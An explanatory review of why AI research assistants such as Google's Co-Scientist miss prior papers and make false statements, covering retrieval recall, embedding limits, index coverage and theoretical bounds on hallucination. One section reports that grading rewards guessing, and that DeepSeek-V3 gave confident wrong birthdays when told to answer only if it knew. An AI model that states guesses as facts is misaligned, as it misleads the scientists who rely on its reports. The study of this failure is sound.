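# Missed literature and factual errors in scientific hypotheses generated by language models

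## How a research assistant turns literature into a proposal

AI research assistants use large language models to search the scientific literature and propose hypotheses, alone or with a scientist. They usually produce a written proposal that sets out a hypothesis, the reasons for it, its relation to earlier work and a plan to test it. Google's Co-Scientist, which produces proposals mainly in the life sciences, is one of the better documented examples.

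Two failures limit how far a scientist can rely on such a proposal. The assistant can miss prior work, meaning anything already public that bears on whether the hypothesis is new or true. The missing paper may be behind a paywall, not listed in any database, or from a discipline that uses different words for the same thing. The assistant can also hallucinate, meaning it produces a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in its sources. Because of either failure, a laboratory can waste months on an experiment that somebody has already done or on a mechanism that does not exist. A remedy for one failure may do nothing for the other because of how papers get into the assistant's work.

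### What a language model holds and what retrieval adds

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the predictions fit a vast body of text. That text includes many scientific papers, so the parameters encode a lot of science, but they blend the papers together. The model cannot reread a particular paper from its parameters, and they encode a fact repeated in a thousand papers much more reliably than a result from one paper in a small journal.

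General-purpose models often have no access to papers that appeared after their developers collected the training data, according to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026). Models also generate references by predicting text, so they can combine a plausible author, journal and year into a fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. A team from the university and the Allen Institute for AI found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fabricated 78–90% of its research citations. That figure is for an older model and should not be read as a rate for current systems. Fabrication remains a problem whenever a model writes references from its parameters alone, because the prediction procedure does not check them against a library catalogue.

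The standard remedy is retrieval, in which the system finds documents and places them in the model's input before the model writes. The same team's OpenScholar, for example, stores 45 million open-access papers, cut into passages. Each passage has an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The system also computes an embedding for the question and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. The model drafts an answer from those passages and refines it in further rounds. In the team's tests, OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts did. Other assistants query a web search engine or an index, a database of papers such as Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex.

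A reader who has the retrieved passage can check whether it supports the model's sentence, a property known as citation support. The passage may not support the sentence, because the model can misread it or mix it with something from its parameters. The search can also miss relevant papers, and reading the retrieved passages won't reveal this. The share of all relevant papers that a search returns is its recall, and a list of twenty relevant papers looks the same whether the literature contains twenty-two of them or two hundred.

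### From research goal to proposal in Co-Scientist

Gottweis, Weng, Daryin and colleagues describe Co-Scientist in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published in Nature on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia. The system consists of several "agents", each of which is Google's Gemini model with its own instructions. Google DeepMind's announcement from the same day, *Co-Scientist* (2026), groups the agents' work into generating, debating and evolving ideas.

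A scientist first types a research goal in ordinary language, such as finding an existing drug that might work against a certain cancer, and adds any constraints. A supervisor agent breaks the goal into tasks and runs the other agents in parallel.

The system first uses papers when the Generation agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes initial hypotheses from it. The agent also produces some hypotheses through simulated debates, in which the model argues about an idea from the positions of several imagined experts. A finished hypothesis therefore mixes retrieved material with material from the model's parameters, and the wording may not show which is which. A Proximity agent then groups similar hypotheses so that the system does not spend all its effort on variants of one idea.

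The Reflection agent, which Google DeepMind likens to a "virtual peer reviewer", does most of the checking. Its first pass is quick, uses no search and discards hypotheses with obvious flaws. A fuller review searches the web, so papers enter a second time. The agent gathers related work, summarises which parts of the hypothesis are already known and assesses whether the rest is new. This is a novelty check, an automated step that compares an idea with prior work and passes or rejects it. A deeper review breaks the hypothesis into assumptions, breaks those into smaller statements and assesses each one separately. The splitting matters because an error in an assumption that everything else depends on invalidates the hypothesis, while an error in a side detail may not.

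The Ranking agent runs a tournament among the surviving hypotheses. It compares them in pairs, with simulated debates for the strongest, and converts wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. In the standard Elo formula, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A hypothesis with a 200-point lead should win about three comparisons in four. After each comparison, the winner gains points and the loser loses some, and the ratings change more when the result is unexpected.

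A high rating means that Gemini chose the hypothesis in many comparisons, based on the reviews and debates it was given rather than on experiments. The tournament also doesn't correct for papers the search missed. If the Reflection agent failed to find a paper that already tested an idea, the idea looks newer than it is and may win comparisons for that reason.

The Evolution agent then combines, simplifies and reworks the leading hypotheses. It can also search for more papers to fill weak spots in the reasoning, which is the third point at which literature can enter the process. The revised hypotheses join the tournament alongside the originals, so a revision that makes an idea worse does not replace the better version. Meanwhile, a Meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and passes them to the other agents for the next round. After the last round, it writes the summary and research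 proposal that the scientist reads.

Google DeepMind states that the system uses most of its computation to verify hypotheses by cross-checking claims against literature and data. Besides web search, the system can consult ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules and their biological activity, and UniProt, a database of proteins. The team has since built further modules to improve reliability. When an agent compares a statement with a database entry or the text of a paper, it performs external verification, which tests the statement against something other than the model's own judgement. An agent can also assess an assumption by reasoning about it, but the check can then repeat a mistake in the original statement because both come from the same model.

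### Three kinds of claim in one proposal

In one proposal, Co-Scientist suggested a compound called KIRA6 as a new candidate treatment for acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), a fast-growing cancer of the blood and bone marrow. KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps a cell cope when misfolded proteins pile up inside it. Cancer cells often live under that kind of stress, so blocking IRE1α might kill them. KIRA6 later inhibited leukaemia cells in laboratory tests.

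A proposal of this sort makes claims about biology, such as "AML cells need IRE1α to survive", which have to be tested by experiment. It also makes claims about sources, such as "an earlier study reported high IRE1α activity in AML". That claim is true if the study reported it, even if the study was wrong, and anyone who has the paper can check it in minutes. Finally, the proposal claims that nobody has tried KIRA6 against AML before, which is what makes it worth funding as a new idea. This is a claim of absence, a statement that something has not been done or reported.

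The difference matters because each kind of claim can be wrong even when the others are right. For example, a model can report a paper accurately but repeat its error about biology, or make a correct claim about biology but cite a paper that doesn't support it.

A research assistant can read every paper it retrieves correctly and still wrongly claim that something has not been tried. Suppose it retrieves forty papers on IRE1α and leukaemia, finds no mention of KIRA6, and writes that KIRA6 has not been tried in AML. If a forty-first paper, behind a paywall, reports such a test, the claim is false, although the model has invented nothing. A fact-checker that compared the proposal with the forty retrieved papers would not find the error. Finding no such test in the retrieved papers makes the claim more likely but cannot prove it, and how much more likely depends on the recall of the search.

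Whether a novelty claim is true also depends on its wording. In February 2016, cancer researchers had reported in an open-access journal that AML cell lines and patient samples had raised levels of XBP1, the molecule through which IRE1α acts, and that four other IRE1α inhibitors blocked the processing of XBP1 in AML cells. That paper refutes the claim "nobody has tried blocking IRE1α in AML" but not the narrower claim "nobody has tried KIRA6 against AML". A proposal can shift from the narrower claim to the broader one without anyone noticing, and a reader who sees only the word "novel" cannot tell which claim the search was meant to support.

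A proposal can make such claims more honestly by describing the search: "A search of these databases, on this date and with these terms, found no test of KIRA6 in AML." Readers can then repeat the search or judge how much it covered. This wording makes the proposal less impressive, but it stays true if a paper the search missed turns up later.

### The limits that Co-Scientist's developers state

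In their Nature paper, Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on open-access literature and has little access to negative results. They also acknowledge that it can draw on unreliable sources and repeat factual errors made by its underlying language model.

Reliance on open access mostly threatens claims that something is absent from the literature, and this problem is not unique to Co-Scientist. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), which presents another multi-agent research system, describes the same constraint and treats it as common to current AI research agents. It estimates that about 46–50% of newly published papers are openly available and infers that such systems may miss around half of the relevant literature, depending on the field. This inference is rough, because the percentage covers new papers across all disciplines and an assistant can often read the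 abstract of an article whose full text it cannot open. The same paper cites a 2025 comparison by Lau and Golder, in which AI literature tools limited to open access had a sensitivity (recall) of 39.5%, against 94.5% for traditional comprehensive searches. Paywalls may not explain the whole gap, since a comprehensive search also uses more databases and more carefully built queries.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested search tools against a benchmark of 102 articles. Finding an article depended on whether a tool could access it and search its text. Before login, the tools missed articles mostly because they couldn't access them, and they could find far more with a researcher's subscriptions. A better model may therefore not help much if it searches only the open web, and two scientists using the same assistant can get different answers about whether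 an idea is new because only one is logged in to a university library. Even after login, some older literature is available online only as images of pages, and Google Scholar and the American Meteorological Society restrict automated access.

Researchers publish failed experiments much less often than successful ones, so a research assistant would miss many failures even with a subscription to every journal. If two laboratories had tested KIRA6 on leukaemia cells, found no effect and published nothing, the claim that nobody has tried this would be false, but a literature search would not reveal the error. An experienced scientist might have heard about the failure at a conference. An assistant that reads mostly successes will also tend to overestimate how well the evidence supports a proposed biological mechanism.

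When a source is unreliable, the search can work, the model can report the paper correctly and the citation can support the sentence, but the claim is still wrong because the paper is wrong. Imperfect factuality means that the model itself introduces the error, by misreading a result or adding a detail that no source contains. This affects the reviewing agents as much as the generating ones, since all of them run on Gemini. Google DeepMind states in its announcement that cross-checking "ensures" that claims remain grounded and factually accurate, but given the limits reported in the Nature paper, "makes it more likely" would be a fairer description. The announcement also leaves users responsible for any decision they base on the output, and Nature Asia reports that the team emphasizes keeping a scientist in the loop. That scientist has a laboratory, and may also have subscriptions and colleagues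 that the system lacks.

Several kinds of evidence can help show how often these failures occur and what reduces them. Theory can show that some errors must occur under stated assumptions, but it rarely gives their frequency in practice. Audits of indexes show which papers a search could never have returned. If researchers fix the set of relevant papers in advance, they can measure what share of them an assistant finds (its recall) and see which of those it uses. Researchers can count fabricated references and unsupported citations fairly easily, but the counts are little help in judging an assistant's claim that no earlier work exists. Checking such a claim requires experts who know the field, or a documented case in which someone later produced the missing paper. A handful of these cases proves that the failure happens but does not show how common it is. Tests of new designs for retrieval,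 novelty checking and fact-checking can show whether a remedy works, provided that the testers' list of correct answers is complete.

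## What theory predicts about missed papers and false statements

A relevant paper can drop out of a research assistant's work at four points. The index may not list it, the search may not return it, the model may not read what the search returned, or the model may read the paper and make no use of it. The chance that the paper shapes the proposal is therefore a product:

P(indexed) × P(retrieved, given indexed) × P(read, given retrieved) × P(used, given read)

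With the invented values 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.216, or about 0.22. Although each value is at least 0.5, nearly four in five relevant papers are not reflected in the proposal. The product also helps in deciding what to fix. With these values, a perfect index would raise the product only to 0.24, while a model that read everything the search returned would double it to 0.43. The real values differ by field and system, and later sections report measurements of index coverage and of what assistants do with the papers they find.

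### What the product assumes

Each factor applies only to papers that got through the earlier steps, so the multiplication is valid even if the four steps aren't independent, but each factor has to be measured on those papers. Suppose half of the relevant papers are well known, and the search returns 90% of them and the model reads 80% of those returned. The other half are obscure, and for them the figures are 30% and 20%. On average the search returns 60% of the papers. Multiplying that by 50%, the plain average of the two reading rates, suggests that the model reads 30% of the relevant papers. It actually reads 39%, because most of the papers that reach the reading step are well known. The chance for an obscure paper is only 6%, so even the correct average is misleading if the paper that matters is obscure.

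The product also covers only one way a paper's result can reach the proposal. The model may have learned the result during training, or it may read a review article that describes the missing paper. An assistant such as Co-Scientist, which searches at several stages, also has several chances to find the paper. Three independent attempts, each with a 0.216 chance of success, would raise the chance of at least one success to about 0.52. But attempts by the same model in the same index are unlikely to be independent, since later searches will often miss the paper for the same reason the first one did.

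If an assistant often misses relevant papers, its failure to find an earlier test of a hypothesis is only weak evidence that no test exists, however confidently the assistant words it. In an invented example, an expert puts the chance that somebody has already tested a hypothesis at 30%, and the assistant has a 22% chance of finding and using the report of such a test if there is one. If the assistant finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the test exists only to 0.3 × 0.78 / (0.3 × 0.78 + 0.7), or about 25%. If the assistant had a 90% chance of finding the report, the chance that the test exists would fall to about 4%.

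### When two fields use different words

The simplest reason a search can miss an indexed paper is that the paper and the query use different terms. For example, statisticians write "ridge regression" and numerical analysts write "Tikhonov regularisation" for essentially the same calculation. A researcher who knows only one of these names may mistake a method that is new to their field for one that is new to science.

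Keyword search can miss relevant papers that use different words from the query. Its standard scoring formula, BM25, gives a document points for each query word it contains, with more points for rare words. A document that contains none of the query's words scores zero, whatever its subject. The usual remedy is to add all the synonyms to the query, but someone from outside the other field is unlikely to know them.

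Embedding search should do better, since it compares lists of numbers that represent meaning. It can match "glasses" with "spectacles" if the embedding model was trained on text that uses the two words in similar ways. Technical terms from distant fields rarely appear together, so a model may have had little chance to learn that they are related. A model also loses detail when it compresses a whole passage into one vector (the list of numbers), and *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) treats this compression as a cause of missed documents. A rare term that makes up three words of a long passage may barely affect the vector. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found related blind spots in off-the-shelf embedding retrievers, which did badly on particular named entities. Simple probes could predict these blind spots, so the misses are not random, and a paper about an affected entity may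 stay hidden through many differently worded searches.

In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) tested how changes in wording affect keyword search and embedding search. They took a small collection of documents on which keyword search did very well and replaced the items in it with synonyms. The score of BM25, a keyword search method, fell by more than 89%, which put it below most of the embedding models. The score of Qwen3 Embedding, a 2025 model, fell by 38.9%. Embeddings therefore reduce the vocabulary problem but don't remove it. The test used everyday synonyms rather than the specialist terms that two disciplines use for the same thing.

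### How many sets of papers can a vector search return?

Weller and colleagues' main result concerns a different weakness of embedding search, which would remain even if every field used the same words. In the usual design, the system represents each document and each query as a single unit vector with a fixed number of entries, its dimension d. It scores a document by the dot product of its vector and the query's, which is large when the two point in similar directions, and returns the k documents with the highest scores.

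Now suppose that a collection holds n documents and that, for every possible set of k documents, some query should return exactly that set. Suppose also that every document in the set must outscore every document outside it by a gap of at least 2γ, so that small errors do not spoil the ranking. Two queries that point in almost the same direction rank all the documents almost alike, so queries for different sets have to point in noticeably different directions. Only a limited number of well-separated directions fit into d dimensions. Weller and colleagues count them with a standard volume argument and obtain

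d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. For a million documents, sets of ten and γ = 0.1, the bound is 52 dimensions. For sets of 100 it is 425. Search engines that cover the web mostly use vectors with fewer than 1,000 entries, and the largest vectors in research have about 4,096. Whatever the dimension, then, a large enough demand for different combinations will exceed it, and some set of documents will be one that no query can return.

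To see whether this matters for real models, Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT. Each document lists things that an invented person likes, and each query has the form "who likes X?" Exactly two people match each query. All the matches come from a group of 46 people, a size chosen because it gives 1,035 possible pairs, enough for each of the 1,000 queries to have a different one. The full version has 50,000 documents, including those for these 46 people.

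The queries are simple enough for a child to answer, but the leading embedding models of 2025 struggled to place 20% of the right documents among their first 100 results. When they had only the 46 documents to search, none of them solved the task, even with 20 results allowed per query. BM25 came close to a perfect score on the full version because the queries and documents share their key words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents together with the 1,000 queries, answered every query correctly, so the text contained the necessary information and the embedding step lost it.

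Whether dimension caused the failures is less clear. Weller and colleagues showed that vectors with just 12 entries can solve the 46-document version if a computer adjusts them directly to fit the answers. The models they tested use vectors with 1,024 to 4,096 entries at full size. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) then proved that the smallest dimension that allows the widest possible gap is proportional to k × log(n/k), so it grows only logarithmically with the number of documents, n. If the gap can be arbitrarily small, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for a collection of any size, though rounding errors would ruin such a ranking.

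The same work changes how to interpret the figure of 425 dimensions for sets of 100. Bangachev and colleagues calculate that the widest possible margin for sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k), or 0.05 when k is 100, so no number of dimensions can give every such set a margin of 0.1. The difficulty comes from large result sets rather than large collections. It therefore matters less to a scientist looking for the one paper that refutes an idea than to one who needs all 100 papers on a subject.

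*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) points to training as the bigger obstacle. On realistic benchmarks, embedding retrievers often performed far below what their document vectors would allow, because a good query vector existed but the model had not learned to produce it. The paper also proves that learning to do so can be hard for a broad class of algorithms that learn from statistical averages over the data. Together, these results support the conclusion that single-vector search can fail badly on simple requests for unusual combinations of documents, and that longer vectors alone may not fix this. That conclusion is narrower than the one people often draw from LIMIT. Weller and colleagues' theorem does not show which scientific queries will fail, and they state that they cannot predict this. The theorem also leaves open what happens when a user will accept most of the right documents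 rather than all of them.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

New hypotheses often come from unusual combinations of documents. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published papers but that nobody has drawn, because nobody has read the papers together. In his simplest model, one literature reports that A affects B and another reports that B affects C, so anyone who read both could infer that A may affect C. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures "noninteractive" if neither cites the other and no later paper cites them together.

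Swanson's first example linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease, a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, describes his search. Swanson looked up Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and red cells that did not bend easily. He then searched the literature on such blood factors for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. In this example, A is fish oil, B is the blood changes and C is Raynaud's, and the inference is that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

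*Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) draws its evidence from 25 articles on fish oil and the blood and 34 on how similar blood changes might relieve Raynaud's. Citations did not connect the two groups, so a researcher who followed the reference lists of one would never have reached the other.

A clinical trial soon followed. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil as a placebo and measured how long cold took to cut off blood flow in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease behind it, cold no longer triggered an attack in five of 11 who took fish oil, against one of nine who took olive oil. The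 trial found no such benefit in secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another illness. Swanson had cited an early summary of the trial as support for his hypothesis without limiting the claim to primary Raynaud's. The full results support only part of his hypothesis and come from a small number of patients.

Interest in fish oil for Raynaud's did not last either. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers on the two and found five. Three were about text mining, one was the trial, and one reported no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's came with a disorder of blood proteins. Swanson and Smalheiser reported more follow-up for a second prediction, that a lack of magnesium plays a part in migraine. They had found 11 indirect links between the two, and by 1996 more than 12 research groups had reported either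 a magnesium deficiency in migraine or a good response to supplements.

For a research assistant, this suggests that the papers relevant to a proposal include more than those on its topic. In 1985 a search for papers on both fish oil and Raynaud's would have returned nothing useful, and the claim that nobody had proposed the treatment may well have been correct. But the index already contained the papers that made the proposal sensible. To infer the link, an assistant has to find and use at least one paper from each side. If each side had only one paper, and each paper had the 0.22 chance from the earlier example, an assistant would use both less than 5% of the time, assuming independence. Swanson's two groups had 25 and 34 papers, which makes this much more likely, unless a difference in vocabulary hides a whole group.

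The structure can also hide evidence against a hypothesis. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) counted hidden refutations and qualifications of a hypothesis among the forms of undiscovered public knowledge. Swanson and Smalheiser found a possible example in indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug that seemed to protect against Alzheimer's disease. One indirect link suggested that the drug might instead worsen patients' thinking. They had not seen this possibility in the papers on indomethacin and Alzheimer's, so they wrote to neuroscientists about it. An assistant that searched only for papers on both the drug and the disease would have found the evidence of benefit but missed this possible harm.

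Davies (1990), in *Generating New Knowledge by Retrieving Information*, described two ways that gaps in databases affect this kind of discovery. Some connections are missed because the search never brings their two halves together. Others are found but "will turn out not to be new after all", because a paper outside the database, or one that the search failed to return, had already suggested them. This description also fits assistants built on chatbots, which first appeared 33 years later. An assistant with poor recall will propose fewer true combinations and will more often be wrong when it calls a combination new.

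Combinations are plentiful. Wren processed 12.9 million records from MEDLINE, the main database of biomedical abstracts, and built a network of 10.9 million associations among about 113,000 terms. Almost any term has an indirect link to most of the others, often through words as general as "blood". When Wren ranked everything connected to Raynaud's by the number of shared intermediates, fish oil came 1,025th. A more refined measure put it at 1,512th. The two measures worked better for magnesium and migraine, at 166th and 458th, but few scientists would read that far down a list. A language model ranks links with more knowledge than word counts provide, but it still has to pick the promising link from an enormous number of unpromising ones. Swanson and Smalheiser regarded the indirect link as a suggestion to investigate rather than proof that A affects C.

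### Why training produces false statements

Even with perfect retrieval, a model could still make false statements, because it can write things that no paper contains. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some of these errors follow from the statistics of training, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Kalai and Vempala's proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523 isn't arbitrary, because anyone who has learned arithmetic can work it out. The proof also assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala adapt this to text. If a calibrated model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing each statement in a group,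 then each of those statements should make up, on average, one millionth of real text.

The training text cannot contain every arbitrary fact, so some of the facts in future text will be new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method in the 1940s and 1950s for estimating how many. If one document were removed at random from the collection, the fact in it would be missing from the rest only if no other document stated it. The share of documents whose fact appears exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next document will contain a fact the collection lacks.

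A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for statements it has never seen. It has no way to tell the true ones among them from the false, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of what it produces there will be false. Kalai and Vempala's bound is, in words:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

It holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, assuming all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. One correction shrinks as the collection grows, and the other is small when plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

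Suppose a million training documents each contain one arbitrary fact, and 150,000 of those facts appear in no other document, so the share of facts seen once is 0.15. The correction for the size of the collection is 7 divided by the square root of a million, or 0.007, and the other correction is negligible if false statements are numerous enough. A perfectly calibrated model must then hallucinate in at least about 14% of its statements of this kind. If its miscalibration is 0.10, the minimum falls to about 4%.

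These numbers illustrate the reasoning and are not a forecast for any particular model. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in experiments that the relationship's coefficients varied a good deal with the type of model, its size and the data, so they relied on the general pattern rather than the exact formula. The bound also depends on its assumptions. According to *Innovation* (2026), without one of the regularity conditions the error term grows with the number of training documents, and the bound no longer rules anything out once the collection is large enough relative to the stock of unseen statements.

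Kalai and Vempala point out that a paper's title usually appears many times, in other papers' reference lists, on its authors' web pages and in several indexes. Few references are facts seen only once, so the bound does not force a model to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one other cause of fabricated references. But a dose or an effect size may appear in one table of one article and nowhere else. On this reasoning, a model working from memory could learn to cite real papers reliably and still misstate their contents.

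### Why models guess instead of abstaining

The 2023 proof had no prompts and no way for a model to say that it does not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added both by comparing writing with a simpler task. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors, and ask which are which. Any language model can do this after a fashion, by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold. If it sorts them badly, it will also write badly:

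error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the middle term is small. When a birthday is missing from the training text, there is no pattern to learn, and the model can tell right dates from wrong ones little better than chance. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

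There is reason to expect δ to be small after the main round of training, which adjusts the model to predict text as well as possible. If the model systematically gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training would tend to correct them. Models at this stage, called base models, do tend to be well calibrated. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and answer helpfully. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this later stage and less well calibrated after it, according to measurements published in 2023.

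Since later training can break calibration, it could in principle remove the hallucinations too. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance is above zero, so a model that developers tune to do well on such tests learns to guess. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

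They propose that each test question state a confidence target t and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure should abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 90% sure. This incentive makes sense for literature work, where a confident wrong answer can waste months, while an admitted gap takes a few minutes of searching.

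### Does this make hallucination inevitable?

The proofs that language models hallucinate concern a particular way of training a model, not every possible machine. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, passes sums to a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". The bound does not apply to this program because it is not calibrated to the text of the world, but the program is of little use for proposing hypotheses.

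*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, using arguments from computability theory, the study of what any computer program can calculate. One argument lists all possible models and all possible questions, then builds a set of "true" answers that contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong somewhere. The argument is mathematically valid, but the "true" answers are chosen to contradict the models, and it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about a real subject such as leukaemia. It also counts a refusal to answer as an error. If only false statements count, as this subject requires, a model can avoid this result by abstaining. The statistical bound is more useful for judging a research assistant because it at least identifies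 the facts at risk.

Both arguments apply less fully to an assistant that retrieves sources. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a source it has been given, because a checker could compare the output with the source and filter out mistakes. Kalai and colleagues warn that search is not a complete fix, because the usual grading "still rewards guessing whenever search fails to yield a confident answer".

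That warning links the two failures. When a search misses the paper that contains a measurement, the model can supply a plausible number instead, because it has learned that leaving an answer blank earns no credit. It is most likely to have to guess at obscure facts, reported once in a paper that few others cite, and its parameters are also least reliable for those facts. Missed papers and false statements may therefore be concentrated in the same parts of the literature. This is an inference from the theory, and the strength of the effect still needs to be measured.

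### Errors across a whole proposal

A proposal contains many claims, so small error rates compound. If it makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 20 claims it is about 36%, and with 50 it is under 8%. For a 90% chance that all ten claims are true, each would need about a 99% chance of being true.

Claims in a real proposal are rarely independent. Several may come from one source and so be true or false together. For ten claims at 95%, the chance that all are true can be as high as 95%, if a single mistake would make all ten false. It can't be lower than 50%, because ten 5% risks of error add up to at most 50%. The 60% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore closer to the bottom of the range than the top. A proposal that draws all its claims from one excellent paper is more likely to be free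 of errors than that figure suggests, but if the paper is bad, checking the ten citations separately would miss the problem they share.

For simplicity, Kalai and colleagues count a long answer as an error if it contains a single falsehood, though they note that degrees of error would be more natural. In a chain like Swanson's, however, one false link is enough to make the inference from A to C fail. If each link has a 95% chance of being true, a chain of two has about a 90% chance of holding, and a chain of five has a 77% chance. An assistant that builds longer and more ingenious chains will find connections that people have missed, but it will need more reliable links to make those connections worth testing.

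## What the indexes of scientific literature leave out

An index may hold a paper's full text, its title and abstract, only its title, or nothing at all. Suppose a paper on stress in leukaemia cells reports a test of KIRA6 in one panel of its fourth figure. A title search can match "leukaemia" and "stress" but not the drug. The abstract adds a couple of hundred words about the main findings, which may well leave out KIRA6. Only a full-text search would reliably find the test. Abstracts are often enough for background on IRE1α, but checking a claim that nobody has tried KIRA6 against AML requires the full text.

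*Scholarly AI Search Shortcomings and the Need for Better Metadata* (Webster, 2026) reports that AI search tools depend heavily on a few open sources, including OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and PubMed, and often have only titles, abstracts and some keywords to work with. Semantic Scholar also uses some full text under agreements with publishers. The big subscription indexes, Elsevier's Scopus and Clarivate's Web of Science, rely mainly on titles and abstracts too.

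### Which papers have a record

OpenAlex, a free index run by a nonprofit organisation, listed 271.3 million works in November 2025, according to Borrego and Urbano's *OpenAlex* (2025). The total is a poor measure of coverage because it includes 1.7 million library guides and 3.8 million items of "paratext", such as covers and tables of contents. A better test is to look up each paper from a known list. Borrego and Urbano describe such a test for publications from École des Ponts, a French engineering school. OpenAlex held 93% of those that appeared in Web of Science, Scopus or the French archive HAL. That share is high, but the test covered only one school and only papers that another index already had.

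OpenAlex lists far more African research than the subscription indexes Scopus and Web of Science. The counts in *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) imply that nearly two-thirds of the African works in OpenAlex were in neither of the other two. OpenAlex had abstracts for only 62% of these works, compared with 93% of the works that at least one subscription index also listed. An assistant that switches from Scopus to OpenAlex therefore gains many African papers, but can often search only their titles.

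Some assistants also find papers by following reference lists, which are less complete in OpenAlex than in Web of Science or Scopus. Borrego and Urbano cite a comparison of 16.8 million recent papers that all three indexes include. OpenAlex recorded 586 million references for these papers, about a fifth fewer than Web of Science (725 million) or Scopus (727 million), partly because it drops a reference if it has no record of the cited work.

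Google Scholar covers more kinds of document than the other indexes, including books, reports and theses, and searches their full text. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that a search for "Spanish plume", a weather pattern, returned 183 results in Google Scholar and 11 in Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords. Some of the gap comes from wider coverage and some from full-text search, but the two counts don't show how much each contributes. Google Scholar also does less to check the quality of its sources.

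These comparisons use different papers and different tests, so they don't produce a ranking. None of them includes Semantic Scholar or PubMed. PubMed covers biomedicine, so even a complete PubMed would miss most of the literature on a weather pattern.

### Abstracts that publishers have withdrawn

Borrego and Urbano found that 40% of OpenAlex's records lacked an abstract, but many of those were for items that never had one, such as editorials and covers. *More open abstracts?* (Kramer, 2024) gives a fairer measure by counting only journal articles from 2022–2024 with a DOI, the permanent identifier that most publishers register for a paper. In October 2024, OpenAlex had abstracts for 83% of these articles, while Crossref, the registry to which publishers send their article data, had them for 52%. OpenAlex had more because it also collected abstracts from PubMed and publishers' web pages.

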